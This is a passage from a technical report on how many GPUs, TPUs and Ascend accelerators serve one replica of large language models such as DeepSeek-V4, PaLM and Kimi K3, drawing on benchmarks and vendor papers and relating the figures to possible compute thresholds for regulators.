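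For DeepSeek-R1, Nvidia describes a larger group that spreads the experts over 64 of the rack's 72 GPUs "for clean division". Each GPU then holds exactly four of the 256 experts in each layer, or 232 across the model's 58 mixture-of-experts layers. The other eight GPUs could hold a prefill replica. Nvidia could instead have spread the experts over all 72 GPUs by adding 32 duplicates, as SGLang did on H100s, but prefill would then have needed another rack.

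In Nvidia's main measurement, groups of 32 GPUs sharing the experts produced up to 1.8 times as many tokens per GPU as groups of 8, at 100 tokens per second for each user. Nvidia says models with fewer experts gain less, because the time spent on communication can outweigh the time saved on reading weights.

### From 8 to 16 decode GPUs in under four weeks

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark called InferenceX, which repeats its tests as serving software improves. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro's first six weeks. On the GB300 rack, the first SGLang configurations mostly spread the experts over 8 decode GPUs, fed by one or two prefill workers. By 20 May, the decode group had 16 GPUs, fed by four to twelve prefill workers.

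Each of these prefill workers is a replica of four GPUs. The evidence for this is in the benchmark's code, where ch-wan (2026), in *Add DSV4 FP4 GB300 dynamo-sglang MTP disagg benchmarks*, lists configurations that pair four-GPU prefill workers with decode groups of 8 or 16. One serving instance therefore had the following number of GPUs:

at release: 8 + (1 or 2) × 4 = 12 to 16

on 20 May: 16 + (4 to 12) × 4 = 32 to 64

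The decode replica doubled in size, while the largest instance grew fourfold. Most of the added GPUs went to prefill. The prefill workload was heavy because each test request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Both versions still fit in one rack.

Another SGLang configuration uses the whole rack, but no single replica has more than 32 GPUs. PyTorch's account of the same tuning work explains how to reproduce the setup, whose file name indicates ten four-GPU prefill workers and one 32-GPU decode group on 18 nodes, for a total of 72 GPUs.

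It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the wider groups. Shan and colleagues credit both the new decode layout and a faster four-bit method for running the experts. At roughly 50 tokens per second for each user, PyTorch reports about 11,200 tokens per second per GPU in June, up from 2,200 at release. The June system also had multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding, and many other software fixes.

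### Speed per user against throughput per GPU

The best group size depends on how fast the operator wants the answers. Suppose B requests share a decode replica of N GPUs, and one decode step takes t seconds and gives each request one token. Each user then receives 1/t tokens per second, and each GPU produces B/(N × t). Adding requests makes the step longer, because the GPUs must read more caches and use more experts. But t grows more slowly than B as long as the GPUs spend most of their time reading weights that the requests share. A larger batch therefore produces more tokens per GPU, but each user receives tokens more slowly.

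SemiAnalysis measured this trade-off for V4-Pro on 22 May 2026 with the vLLM software and no speculative decoding. The table shows its results for the GB300 rack. The last column divides combined input and output tokens by the total number of GPUs, including those used for prefill, so it isn't comparable with SGLang's 7,583.

| Requests in progress | Prefill GPUs | Decode GPUs | GPUs per decode replica | GPUs in the serving instance | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per GPU |
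|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 68 | 4 | 72 | 73.4 | 139 |
| 192 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 28 | 36.8 | 1,920 |
| 3,072 | 28 | 32 | 16 | 60 | 25.9 | 6,812 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 17.6 | 10,214 |
| 4,096 | 20 | 8 | 8 | 28 | 14.7 | 10,853 |
| 4,096 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 13.1 | 11,056 |

The replica size in the first two rows is an inference. SemiAnalysis lists 68 and 24 decode GPUs without expert parallelism, so each replica splits its experts by tensor parallelism. Two GPUs could not hold the weights, and 68 is divisible by four but not by eight, so the first row almost certainly has 17 replicas of four GPUs. The second row would have six replicas of four GPUs, which matches a configuration that ch-wan lists.

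The fastest setup in the table uses the whole rack as one serving instance, but that instance is made up of the smallest replicas. With 18 requests spread over 17 replicas, most replicas work on a single request.

The number of tokens that reach each expert helps explain why the best size changes. V4-Pro uses 6 of its 384 routed experts for each token, so an expert gets on average one token for every 64 requests in the batch. The throughput figures imply about 27 requests in each decode replica in the second row, so most experts receive no tokens at a given step. With expert parallelism, some GPUs would wait while others read the experts in use. Tensor parallelism avoids this by giving every GPU an equal slice of each expert.

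In the third row, each decode replica has about 880 requests and each expert gets about 14 tokens per step. Spreading the experts over 16 GPUs now shortens the time each GPU spends reading weights, so the operator can run a large batch and still keep answers fairly fast. In the last row, a single replica of eight GPUs has about 3,000 requests in decode, and each expert gets about 47 tokens. Each weight the GPUs read is already used for many tokens, and slow answers are acceptable, so a wider group would help less. The extra GPUs go to prefill instead.

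The decode replica therefore grew from 4 GPUs at the fastest setting to 16, then shrank to 8 at the cheapest. Six configurations are too few to find the exact best size, but they show that an operator might use several sizes in the same rack, such as one for a fast, expensive service and another for a slow, cheap one.

On the GB200 rack, the instances had 16 to 40 GPUs, and every decode replica probably had eight. Four GB200 GPUs have 768 GB of memory, too little for V4-Pro's weights, whereas four GB300s have 1,152 GB. At 27 tokens per second per user, the GB300 rack had 2.83 times the GB200 rack's throughput per GPU, although it has only 1.5 times the memory and the same memory speed. SemiAnalysis attributes the difference to configurations that need more memory than the GB200 has. This explanation is convincing for the small prefill workers but less so for the 16-GPU decode group, because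 16 GB200s have about 3 TB. Engineers may not have tuned a wider decode group for the older rack yet.

### Longer prompts and other models

By August 2026 SemiAnalysis had added a test that replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a median input of 88,000 tokens and a median output of 413 for the DeepSeek runs. Agents send their whole history with each step, and the system can reuse most of the earlier results if it cached them.

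The units were slightly larger than in the spring. One GB300 configuration had three prefill replicas of 8 GPUs each and a decode replica of 16, for an instance of 40 GPUs. A similar GB200 configuration had two prefill replicas of 8 and a decode replica of 12, for a total of 28 GPUs. In the middle of the speed range, some GB300 configurations had decode replicas of 32 GPUs.

The larger GB300 setup handled more sessions at once but took longer to produce the first token. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* explains that agents start helper agents in bursts, and the prefill GPUs have to process each helper's new prompt in full. Adding GPUs to the decode group does not shorten this delay.

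For MiniMax M3, a smaller model with 432 billion parameters, ordinary servers with eight B200s or B300s gave more throughput per dollar than the racks. The best results came from replicas of just two B300s. Quilici and colleagues attribute the racks' weaker results to a lack of well-tuned software for wide groups and a router that could not keep up with so many long prompts, so better software might reverse the result.

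Another reason, which may be harder to remove, is that when each GPU keeps the caches of its own requests, a session that returns to a different GPU has to start over. The more GPUs a group has, the more chances the router has to pick the wrong one. On a GB200 rack, four GPUs that worked this way reused only 28.8 percent of the cached input, where 96 percent was possible in theory, and had 0.6 times the throughput of four GPUs that used plain tensor parallelism.

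Very large models need more GPUs per replica. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on a single server of eight B200s. But at four bits per weight it would take up about 1,400 GB, which would fit on five GB300 GPUs, and eight would leave room for caches. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, Quilici and colleagues say that fast service would need software tuned for groups of 32 GPUs.

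Nvidia's ready-made configurations for customers also use only part of a rack. One for V4-Pro on GB200s has 8 GPUs for prefill and 8 for decode. Nvidia's *DeepSeek V3.2 NVFP4* splits 32 GPUs into two prefill and two decode replicas of 8 each, and *GLM-5 NVFP4* uses 4 GPUs for prefill and one replica of 16 for decode. These are starting points, and a large operator would probably tune its own.

### Serving instances that span racks

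Some serving instances are larger than a rack. Nvidia points to DeepSeek-V4 setups of more than 100 GPUs, which would need at least two NVL72 racks. The replicas in these setups can still be small, because prefill and decode replicas can sit in different racks and exchange data over the ordinary network.

The slower links are fast enough to transfer a prompt's cache, as a rough calculation shows. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 KB per token, the cache for an 8,000-token prompt is about 560 MB, which one GPU's 50 GB/s connection could move in about 11 milliseconds. This transfer happens only once per request, whereas expert parallelism in V3 requires 116 exchanges for every generated token. An operator therefore has good reason to keep each decode replica inside one rack, but much less reason to keep the whole instance there.

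Nvidia has also announced a design in which a single replica would span racks. *Nvidia*, a review of the company's March 2026 announcements by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), describes a rack of 256 LPUs, chips that Nvidia obtained through a licensing deal with the start-up Groq. GPUs would handle attention and LPUs would run the experts. Tokens would travel between them over Ethernet at every layer, so both groups of chips would belong to the same replica.

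LPUs could make the chip count much higher. Each has only 500 MB of fast on-chip memory, so a rack of 256 has 128 GB. Storing all of DeepSeek-V3's experts in on-chip memory in FP8 would take more than 1,300 LPUs, or just over five racks. Each LPU has about a quarter of the FP8 speed of a GB200 GPU, so counting chips would greatly overstate such a replica's computing power.

### The next racks, in packages and dies

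The names of Nvidia's next racks don't reliably indicate their size, because the company has changed what it counts. It first announced the successor to the GB300 rack as Vera Rubin NVL144, counting the two dies in each of the rack's 72 GPU packages. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* reports that Nvidia has gone back to counting packages, so the same rack is now the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia published benchmark results for it in August 2026.

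The name NVL576 has had two meanings. In 2025 it referred to a single rack with 144 packages of four dies each, as Heise's *Kyber Rack* explains. In the March 2026 plans that Patel and colleagues describe, it refers to eight racks with 72 packages each, or four times as many packages in total. Nvidia uses both ways of counting in one post. It counts packages when it uses the new name NVL72 for Vera Rubin, but counts dies when it says that the Kyber rack connects 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs.

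Kyber is Nvidia's design for a denser rack, with 144 packages. It was due in 2027 with the Rubin Ultra chip, but SemiAnalysis reported that circuit board problems have delayed it, according to James (2026) in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*. Nvidia responded that its roadmap was intact. The Decoder reports that Nvidia has also dropped a stopgap called NVL72x2. The number of dies in each Rubin Ultra package is uncertain too, since Schilling reports in *Probleme beim Packaging* that Nvidia has cancelled the four-die version.

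| System | GPU packages in the scale-up domain | Dies | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 144 | In use |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 (formerly NVL144) | 72 | 144 | Benchmark results published |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72 | 72 | 288 as announced, 144 with two-die packages | Announced |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 (one Kyber rack) | 144 | 576 as announced, 288 with two-die packages | Reportedly delayed to 2028 |
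| Rubin Ultra NVL288 (two Kyber racks) | 288 | 1,152 or 576 | On SemiAnalysis's March 2026 roadmap, depends on Kyber |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 (eight racks of 72) | 576 | 2,304 or 1,152 | Announced, with low volumes expected |
| Feynman NVL1152 (eight Kyber racks) | 1,152 | Not settled | Announced for the following generation |

If the delay is real, Nvidia's mass-produced scale-up domain will probably stay at 72 packages until 2028. Larger domains would let operators spread a replica across more GPUs without using slow links, but would not require it. Artificial Analysis's eight-GPU instance of V4.1 Flash takes up a ninth of a Vera Rubin rack, while DeepSeek's decode replica on eight-GPU nodes used twice as many GPUs as a whole NVL72 contains. An inspector can learn from a rack's size how many GPUs can exchange data at full speed, but not how many serve one copy of a model.

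## Google's TPU slices and the sizes that closed laboratories do not publish

Nvidia fixes the size of its scale-up domain when it builds the rack, whereas Google connects thousands of TPUs into one domain and lets software divide it among jobs. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* defines a pod as the whole group of chips on the fast network and a slice as the part of it that one customer rents. A full pod of Ironwood, the seventh TPU generation, has 9,216 chips, 128 times as many as an NVL72 rack. Scher and Thiergart use "pod" in a different sense, and their example has only 128 chips.

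### How software draws the boundaries of a slice

Unlike a GPU in Nvidia's rack, a TPU has direct links only to its nearest neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, and data for a more distant chip passes through the chips in between. The grid is a torus, which means the ends of each row connect to form a ring, so every chip has six neighbours.

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google builds a pod from cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, each filling one rack. Fixed copper cables join the 64 chips inside a cube. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, which run to optical circuit switches. Mirrors inside each switch steer light from one fibre into another, so turning them changes which cubes are directly connected. In the TPU v4 system, 48 switches joined 64 cubes into a pod of 4,096 chips.

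*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when a user starts a job. The user requests a shape, for example 8 × 8 × 8 chips. Google's scheduler picks eight free cubes from anywhere in the pod, and a second program connects the cubes by turning mirrors in the switches. The mirrors move within milliseconds. The software then checks the machines for faults, sets up the routes between chips and starts the job.

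Google introduced the switches largely to keep big training jobs running. In the older TPU v3 pods, a job needed a contiguous block of working chips. With the switches, the scheduler can avoid a cube with a broken machine and use any other free cube. The switches account for less than 5 percent of the system's cost.

The same mechanism lets an operator change how a pod is used. An Ironwood pod consists of 144 cubes, according to Google Cloud. An operator could run all 9,216 chips as one training job this week and divide them next week into 144 serving slices of 64 chips, or 1,152 slices of eight, without moving a cable. An inspector in the data hall would see the same racks either way, because only the mirror positions and the scheduler's records would differ.

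The mirrors separate slices from each other while a job runs. Jouppi and colleagues call this an air gap, since no light passes between slices. Within a single cube, however, copper links always connect the chips, so presumably only software separates two 32-chip slices. Slices can still communicate over the ordinary data-centre network. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists 100 gigabits per second (12.5 GB/s) for each chip on that network, compared with 1,200 GB/s, counting both directions, to its neighbours in the grid.

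### Current pods and slices

For Ironwood, Google lists common slices of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 chips, and the network allows slices up to the full pod. Each chip in these counts is a package of two dies, each with 96 GB of memory. Programming frameworks present the dies as separate devices, so a configuration file that specifies eight devices uses four chips.

Google split its eighth TPU generation into a training chip, TPU 8t, and a serving chip, TPU 8i. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the pod size for each.

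| System | Main purpose | Chips in a full pod | Memory per chip | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood (TPU7x) | Training and serving | 9,216 | 192 GB | 3D torus |
| TPU 8t | Training | 9,600 | 216 GB | 3D torus |
| TPU 8i | Serving and reinforcement learning | 1,152, of which up to 1,024 active | 288 GB | Boardfly |

The 8i pod has about an eighth as many chips as the 8t pod, but 16 times as many as an NVL72 rack. Each board holds four chips, eight boards form a group of 32, and optical switches join 36 groups into a pod of 1,152 chips. Of these, 1,024 are active, and the other 128 are probably spares.

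Google changed the network because a torus suits expert parallelism badly. In an 8 × 8 × 16 torus, data for the most distant chip has to travel half of each ring:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 hops

In the new layout, called Boardfly, the maximum for 1,024 chips is seven hops. By the same formula, a single 4 × 4 × 4 cube needs at most six, so the change would do little to reduce the maximum for a 64-chip replica. Google's choice suggests that it wants to run serving jobs across more chips than one cube holds. But this is weak evidence about replica size, because Google also markets the 8i for reinforcement learning, and a large pod can hold many replicas.

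A chip's intended purpose doesn't limit its use either. Vahdat says in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips can run various workloads. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the 8t's switches can form slices of any size or shape within the 9,600-chip pod. A rule that exempted chips sold for serving would therefore exempt hardware that can also train models.

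In November 2026 Google announced two more eighth-generation TPUs, which will complicate chip counts. Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* reports that the TPU 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, so counting packages would give half the number of chips. The TPU 8tx uses the training chip's silicon on the Boardfly network and is meant for confidential serving. Google had not given full specifications for either, and its product page still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". Ironwood is the newest TPU generally available to customers.

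### Small slices and training

A slice's small size does not show that it is used for serving. Zu and colleagues describe TPU v4 as an accelerator for training, yet most of its slices were no larger than a typical serving replica. Of the slices that Jouppi and colleagues sampled on one day in November 2022, 29 percent had fewer than 64 chips, 61 percent had 192 or fewer, and only about a quarter had 512 or more.

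Google's recipes for Ironwood show the same overlap. Google Cloud explains how to pretrain Llama 3.1 70B on a slice of 64 chips, and a recipe for a DeepSeek model uses 128. These recipes help customers get started and measure speed, so they aren't evidence that anyone would train a frontier model from scratch on so few chips. But the slice in the Llama recipe has the same shape as the one Google's engineers used to serve a much larger model in 2022.

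### PaLM on 64 chips

PaLM is a dense language model with 540 billion parameters, whose weights Google never released. In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022) ran one copy of it on 64 TPU v4 chips, which handled both prefill and decode. With few requests in progress and weights stored at one byte each, the copy generated a token every 29 milliseconds. It took 1.9 seconds to process 64 new tokens from a user, with 1,920 tokens of history already cached, and generate a 64-token reply.

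The weights took up 540 GB, and a TPU v4 has 32 GB of memory, so a slice of 32 chips would have held them. One reason to use more was speed. At each decode step, a chip reads only its own share of the weights. If W is the size of the weights, N the number of chips and M each chip's memory bandwidth, a step takes at least

W / (N × M)

A TPU v4 can read about 1,200 GB per second from its memory, so reading PaLM's weights would take 28 milliseconds on 16 chips and 7 on 64. The rest of the 29 milliseconds on 64 chips went to other work, including communication between the chips.

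Adding chips helps only if communication doesn't grow to cancel the gain. Pope and colleagues compared two ways of cutting the weight matrices in the feed-forward layers. Let B be the number of requests, L the number of tokens each contributes to a step and E the number of values that represent a token. If the operator cuts each matrix along one side only, the exchange takes

2BLE / bandwidth

however many chips there are. Cutting along both sides takes

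8BLE / (√N × bandwidth)

for a model with the usual proportions. The two are equal at 16 chips. At 64, the second method takes half as long as the first, and every further quadrupling of the chips halves the time again. The best cut for 64 chips is 4 ways along one side and 16 along the other, which fits a 4 × 4 × 4 cube neatly.

On TPUs, the fast links extend beyond the four-chip server, so Google's engineers could use tensor parallelism across all 64 chips. A dense model can therefore also need dozens of chips if its users want fast answers.

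Newer chips have reduced that number considerably. Four Ironwood chips have 768 GB of memory, enough for PaLM's weights and a good deal of cache. Four chips would take about 18 milliseconds to read the weights. Matching the old system's 7 milliseconds would require about 11 chips, which in practice means a slice of 16.

### Newer serving slices

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports the first outside measurements of serving on Ironwood. The tests used Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, in FP8. The configurations it describes spread the model over eight devices, or four chips. Depending on the load, the software either splits attention across the devices or gives each device its own requests while all eight share the 512 experts. The same chips handled prefill and decode, so the replica and the serving instance each use four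 chips.

At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second per chip, about 5 percent more than Nvidia's B200 or B300 in the same kind of test. A four-chip replica can therefore be competitive, at least for a model of this size. But customers could not yet use fully optimised software for separating prefill from decode on TPUs, so the test probably shows only the starting point for outside users. Ibarra and colleagues also expect that a pod with more than a thousand chips would allow much wider expert-parallel groups than an NVL72 rack, but they did not measure such a group.

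On older TPUs with less memory, the same models need more chips. Google Cloud's *Serve LLMs using multi-host TPUs on GKE with JetStream and Pathways* covers serving models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which are too large for the TPUs of a single host. With Trillium, the generation before Ironwood, the usual next size up from a single host is a slice of 16 chips, which Ray's *TPU serving* describes as four hosts with four chips each. The table shows the smallest standard slice whose memory exceeds the size of the weights, not counting caches.

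| Model and weight format | Size of weights | Trillium slice (32 GB per chip) | Ironwood slice (192 GB per chip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, one byte per weight | 405 GB | 16 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, FP8 | 671 GB | 32 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mostly four-bit | 893 GB | 32 | 8 |
| Kimi K3, four-bit | about 1,400 GB | 64 | 8 |

Ironwood cannot do four-bit arithmetic directly. If an operator converted the last two models to one byte per weight, each would need a slice of 16 chips. The smallest slice for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters would still be only a quarter of a cube, and a pod has 144 cubes.

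### Amazon's UltraServers

Amazon builds its Trainium chips into similar but much smaller domains. A Trainium2 server has 16 chips in a 4 × 4 grid with wraparound links, and an UltraServer joins four of these servers into one domain of 64 chips, as many as a TPU cube. With 96 GB per chip, the UltraServer has about 6.1 TB of memory, enough for nine copies of DeepSeek-V3's weights with little room left over. The Trainium3 UltraServer, which Amazon released in December 2025, has up to 144 chips and connects them through switches instead of a grid. These hardware counts don't show how many chips one copy of a model uses.

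### Gemini, Claude and GPT

The companies that run the most widely used closed models have disclosed a fair amount about their hardware but little about their replicas. SiliconANGLE's *Google unleashes Ironwood TPUs, new Axion instances as AI inference demand surges* (2025) reports that Google trains and deploys Gemini on TPUs and that Anthropic does the same with Claude. Google Cloud says that Pathways, the software behind Google's internal training and serving, can run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Ibarra and colleagues write that Google has long served Gemini this way. None of these statements gives the number of chips in a group.

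The size of a whole fleet doesn't show how many chips each replica uses. According to Ibarra and colleagues, Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training but also for serving. That would fill more than 100 Ironwood pods, but each replica could still use 8 chips or 800. Anthropic also serves Claude on Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs, whose memory and links differ, so Claude probably runs in replicas of several sizes at once.

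Vahdat says that Google sized the 8i's on-chip memory for the caches of reasoning models in production, and designed Boardfly for the communication that its most capable reasoning models need. These design choices make it plausible that some Gemini replicas are large, but they don't show whether a replica uses 64 chips or 1,024.

The best-known number for OpenAI is an outside estimate. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and that OpenAI served it on groups of 128 GPUs, arranged as 16 pipeline stages of eight GPUs each. If the estimate was right, it applied to GPUs with far less memory than current ones. Seven of the GPUs in a GB300 rack could hold a model of that size at one byte per weight. The estimate suggests that replicas of more than 100 chips may have existed before DeepSeek published its layouts, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI serves its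 models in 2026.

PaLM has the strongest evidence of these cases because Google's own engineers reported the closed model's layout. They described an implementation and its measured speed, but not the configuration of a public service.

### How far open models can stand in

Open models are a good guide to how few chips a closed model could run on, because the weights of either have to fit in memory. At four bits per weight, the weights of a closed model with 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Kimi K3, would take up 5,000 GB. They would fit on 18 GB300 GPUs or an Ironwood slice of 32 chips. At one byte per weight, the model would need 35 GPUs or a slice of 64. Caches would raise these numbers, perhaps doubling them, but a closed model would have to be extremely large before memory alone required more than a few hundred chips per replica.

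They are a much poorer guide to the largest replica a closed laboratory might want. A company with hundreds of millions of users can fill bigger batches than Ant Group or a benchmark team, and bigger batches favour wider groups, up to a point. A closed laboratory may also use far more experts per layer, sell a very fast service at a high price, or have software that makes a group of 500 chips practical. DeepSeek's decode unit went from 320 GPUs to 144 in about two months while the model stayed the same size, so even a correct figure can go out of date quickly.

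The documented cases refute the claim that serving never needs more than 64 or 100 tightly connected chips, but they cannot show that 500 would be enough for everyone. To set a threshold that does not affect serving, a regulator would have to ask Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for their actual layouts. The companies might resist publishing them, because anyone who knew the number of chips in a replica and the memory of each chip could calculate an upper limit on the model's size.

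## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei has published more detail about its serving layouts than Google, Anthropic or OpenAI. Its CloudMatrix 384 is a scale-up domain of 384 Ascend 910C accelerators, more than five times as many chips as an NVL72 rack has. Each accelerator, which Huawei calls an NPU, is a package of two dies, so the machine has 768 dies. Huawei's engineers have run single decode replicas on 64, 144, 160 and all 384 accelerators.

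### One network across 16 racks

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a system of 48 nodes, each with eight NPUs, four CPUs and seven switch chips. The nodes fill 12 racks, and four more racks hold a second tier of switches that connects all 384 NPUs and 192 CPUs to one another. Data moves between nodes at a speed within 3 percent of the speed inside a node.

The switches determine the number of NPUs. Each second-tier switch chip has 48 ports and uses one port per node, so the network can connect 48 nodes of eight NPUs, or 384 in total. A machine with 192 or 288 NPUs would also use all its switch ports, but one with 256 would leave 11 percent of them idle. The machine's size therefore doesn't reflect the needs of any particular model.

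*UBEP* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a network bandwidth of 392 GB/s, nearly eight times the 50 GB/s of ordinary networks between nodes but less than half what a GPU gets inside Nvidia's rack. But slower chips need less bandwidth. Huawei's efficiency figures imply that one NPU performs about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At that speed, about 244 GB/s would be enough to keep it busy under DeepSeek's rule for V4-Pro.

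### Why Huawei joins so many chips

One NPU has about three quarters of the 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H100 and 30 percent of the speed of a GB200 GPU. Huawei compensates by using 384 NPUs, which gives the whole machine about 1.6 times the 8-bit speed of a GB200 NVL72 rack. According to *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on physics simulation, each NPU package has 128 GB of memory. That adds up to about 49 TB, 3.6 times as much as the NVL72 rack.

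Huawei gives a different reason for the design. In conventional clusters, slow links between nodes force many operators to keep tensor and expert parallelism inside a single node, and the new network removes that limit. Huawei designed the machine before mixture-of-experts models became common, so it did not build the network specifically for wide expert parallelism. Export controls probably matter too, although the paper does not give them as a reason. Shan and colleagues note that the US government heavily restricts shipments of Nvidia's chips to China, and a supplier with less powerful chips can still connect more of them.

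A larger machine also leaves a smaller share of its chips unallocated when jobs differ in size. Huawei used production records to simulate future workloads in which each job needed a block of NPUs inside one machine. When the average block was about ten NPUs, less than 3 percent of a 384-NPU machine, that machine could keep more than 94 percent of its NPUs allocated, while a 224-NPU machine stayed below 91 percent.

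### CloudMatrix-Infer: one expert on each die

Huawei and the Chinese start-up SiliconFlow built a serving system called CloudMatrix-Infer and tested it with DeepSeek-R1 in June 2025. Its decode layout resembles DeepSeek's original 320-GPU plan, but it puts one expert on each die instead of one on each GPU:

256 routed experts + 32 duplicates + 32 copies of the shared expert = 320 dies = 160 packages

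The wide group uses some extra memory because every die reserves space for tokens arriving from each of the others. With 320 dies, the reserved space is about 645 MB per die, or 1 percent of its 64 GB.

A prefill replica has 16 packages (32 dies). Each die holds eight routed experts, one duplicate and one copy of the shared expert. The test used one decode replica and six prefill replicas:

160 + 6 × 16 = 256 packages = 512 dies

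The 256 packages made up two thirds of the machine. They formed a single serving instance because all the NPUs could read from a shared pool of caches in the CPUs' memory.

In prefill with 4,096-token prompts, each NPU processed 5,655 tokens per second in the default system, or 6,688 assuming a perfectly even load on the experts. In decode, each NPU generated 1,943 tokens per second while serving 96 requests, and users waited 49.4 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek's production service generated 1,850 tokens per second on each H800, so the two chips perform roughly equally in decode.

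Huawei measured prefill and decode separately, but the ratio of six prefill replicas to one decode replica looks realistic. At the default rate, the prefill replicas could process about 543,000 tokens per second and the decode replica could generate about 311,000, or 1.75 prompt tokens for each generated token. In DeepSeek's statistics from February 2025, the ratio of prompt tokens to generated tokens was about 1.6, excluding cached prompt tokens.

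It is less clear that decode needed 160 packages. The replica had 15,360 requests in progress, each contributing two tokens per step, as in Ant Group's system. With even routing, each expert would get

15,360 × 2 × 8/256 = 960 tokens

per step. Memory speed stops being the bottleneck at about 234 tokens per expert on this chip, by the same rough calculation from peak speeds as for the H800 and H20. A group of 40 packages with the same load per package would already reach 240. The wide group has a stronger justification when users want fast answers. To get below 15 milliseconds per token, Huawei cut the load to 8 requests per NPU, which lowered output to 538 tokens per second per NPU. Each expert then got about 80 tokens per step, and a group of 40 packages would have supplied only 20.

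### xDeepServe: a replica that fills the machine

*xDeepServe* (2025), by Huawei Cloud's XDS team, describes the company's production system of the same name, which also runs on the CloudMatrix 384. In one test, a single decode replica of DeepSeek-R1 used every die in the machine. The experts ran on 288 dies and attention on the other 480, which were divided into three groups of 160. Prefill ran on other servers, so the full serving instance was larger than one CloudMatrix 384.

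The team used three attention groups because the experts finish their work much sooner. Each group splits its requests into two batches, and attention takes about 0.7 milliseconds per layer for each batch, or 1.4 milliseconds for both. The experts need only 0.12 milliseconds per batch. The share of time in which they have work is therefore about

one attention group: 2 × 0.12 / 1.4 ≈ 17 percent

three attention groups: 6 × 0.12 / 1.4 ≈ 51 percent

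Each request uses the experts and only one of the attention groups, so the smallest part of this replica that could work alone would have 448 dies, or 224 packages.

Using the whole machine did not increase throughput per chip. In another test, the team ran attention and experts together on 144 packages (288 dies), which also handled prefill before decoding began. With prompts and answers of about 2,000 tokens each and an average of 60 requests per die, both tests produced about 2,400 tokens per second per package at roughly 50 milliseconds per token. Separating attention from the experts may still help with long contexts, because an operator can add attention chips without adding expert chips.

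Huawei's example of a typical production deployment is much smaller. The instance uses 128 packages, a third of the machine, split into four prefill replicas of 16 packages each and one decode replica of 64 packages (128 dies). Prompts averaged 13,000 tokens and answers 2,100. Users got the first token after 0.9 seconds and each later token 34.8 milliseconds after the one before.

The team doesn't explain why it chose 64 packages, but its measurements show how much the slowest die can delay a large group. In the 144-package test, returning the experts' results took 312 microseconds on average but almost 3 milliseconds in the worst case. Huawei also changed the software so that a replica with a failed die could drop some duplicate experts and continue on fewer dies.

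In production, an instance can also extend beyond the CloudMatrix 384. Huawei keeps decode on that machine but runs some prefill replicas on older Ascend servers, which send finished caches to it over ordinary networks.

In newer work, Liu and colleagues also used a 128-die group to run DeepSeek-R1 and V3.2, with two experts on each die. Their new communication software made the slowest tokens up to 11.1 percent faster on the same number of dies.

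### Smaller groups for DeepSeek-V4

Published layouts for the V4 models on Huawei chips are smaller still. vLLM's guide for Ascend hardware says that V4-Pro needs at least two servers of eight 128 GB packages each, or 16 packages. The weights would take up nearly all of one server's 1,024 GB. The guide's example with separate prefill and decode uses two servers for each phase, or 32 packages per instance.

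V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, has 284 billion parameters, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*. SGLang's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* lists one setup that runs prefill and decode on the same 8 packages and another that uses 16 packages to run them separately.

Shan and colleagues analyse a recording of a V4 model running on Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT. The software divided the work among 16 "ranks", each a separate process with its own share of the experts. They call the model V4-Pro in their heading but Flash in their text, and Flash would fit such a small group better. They don't say whether a rank is a die or a package. The Ascend 950 has two dies per package, so the replica had either 8 or 16 packages. Even 16 packages is only a quarter of the size of xDeepServe's production decode replica.

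Huawei may still use wide groups. The recording comes from a demonstration on a newer chip, possibly with a much smaller model. Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek has served part of its official API on Huawei hardware since V4's release, but they do not say how many chips each replica uses.

The letters DT stand for "decode and training", so an inspector can learn no more from the chip's intended purpose than from that of Google's TPUs. Huawei sells a cheaper version, the 950PR, for prefill and recommendation systems.

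### Larger SuperPoDs

Huawei calls machines of this kind SuperPoDs, and it has announced larger ones. In September 2025 it presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, planned for late 2026, and the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, with 15,488 Ascend 960 chips, planned for late 2027. These have about 21 and 40 times as many chips as the CloudMatrix 384.

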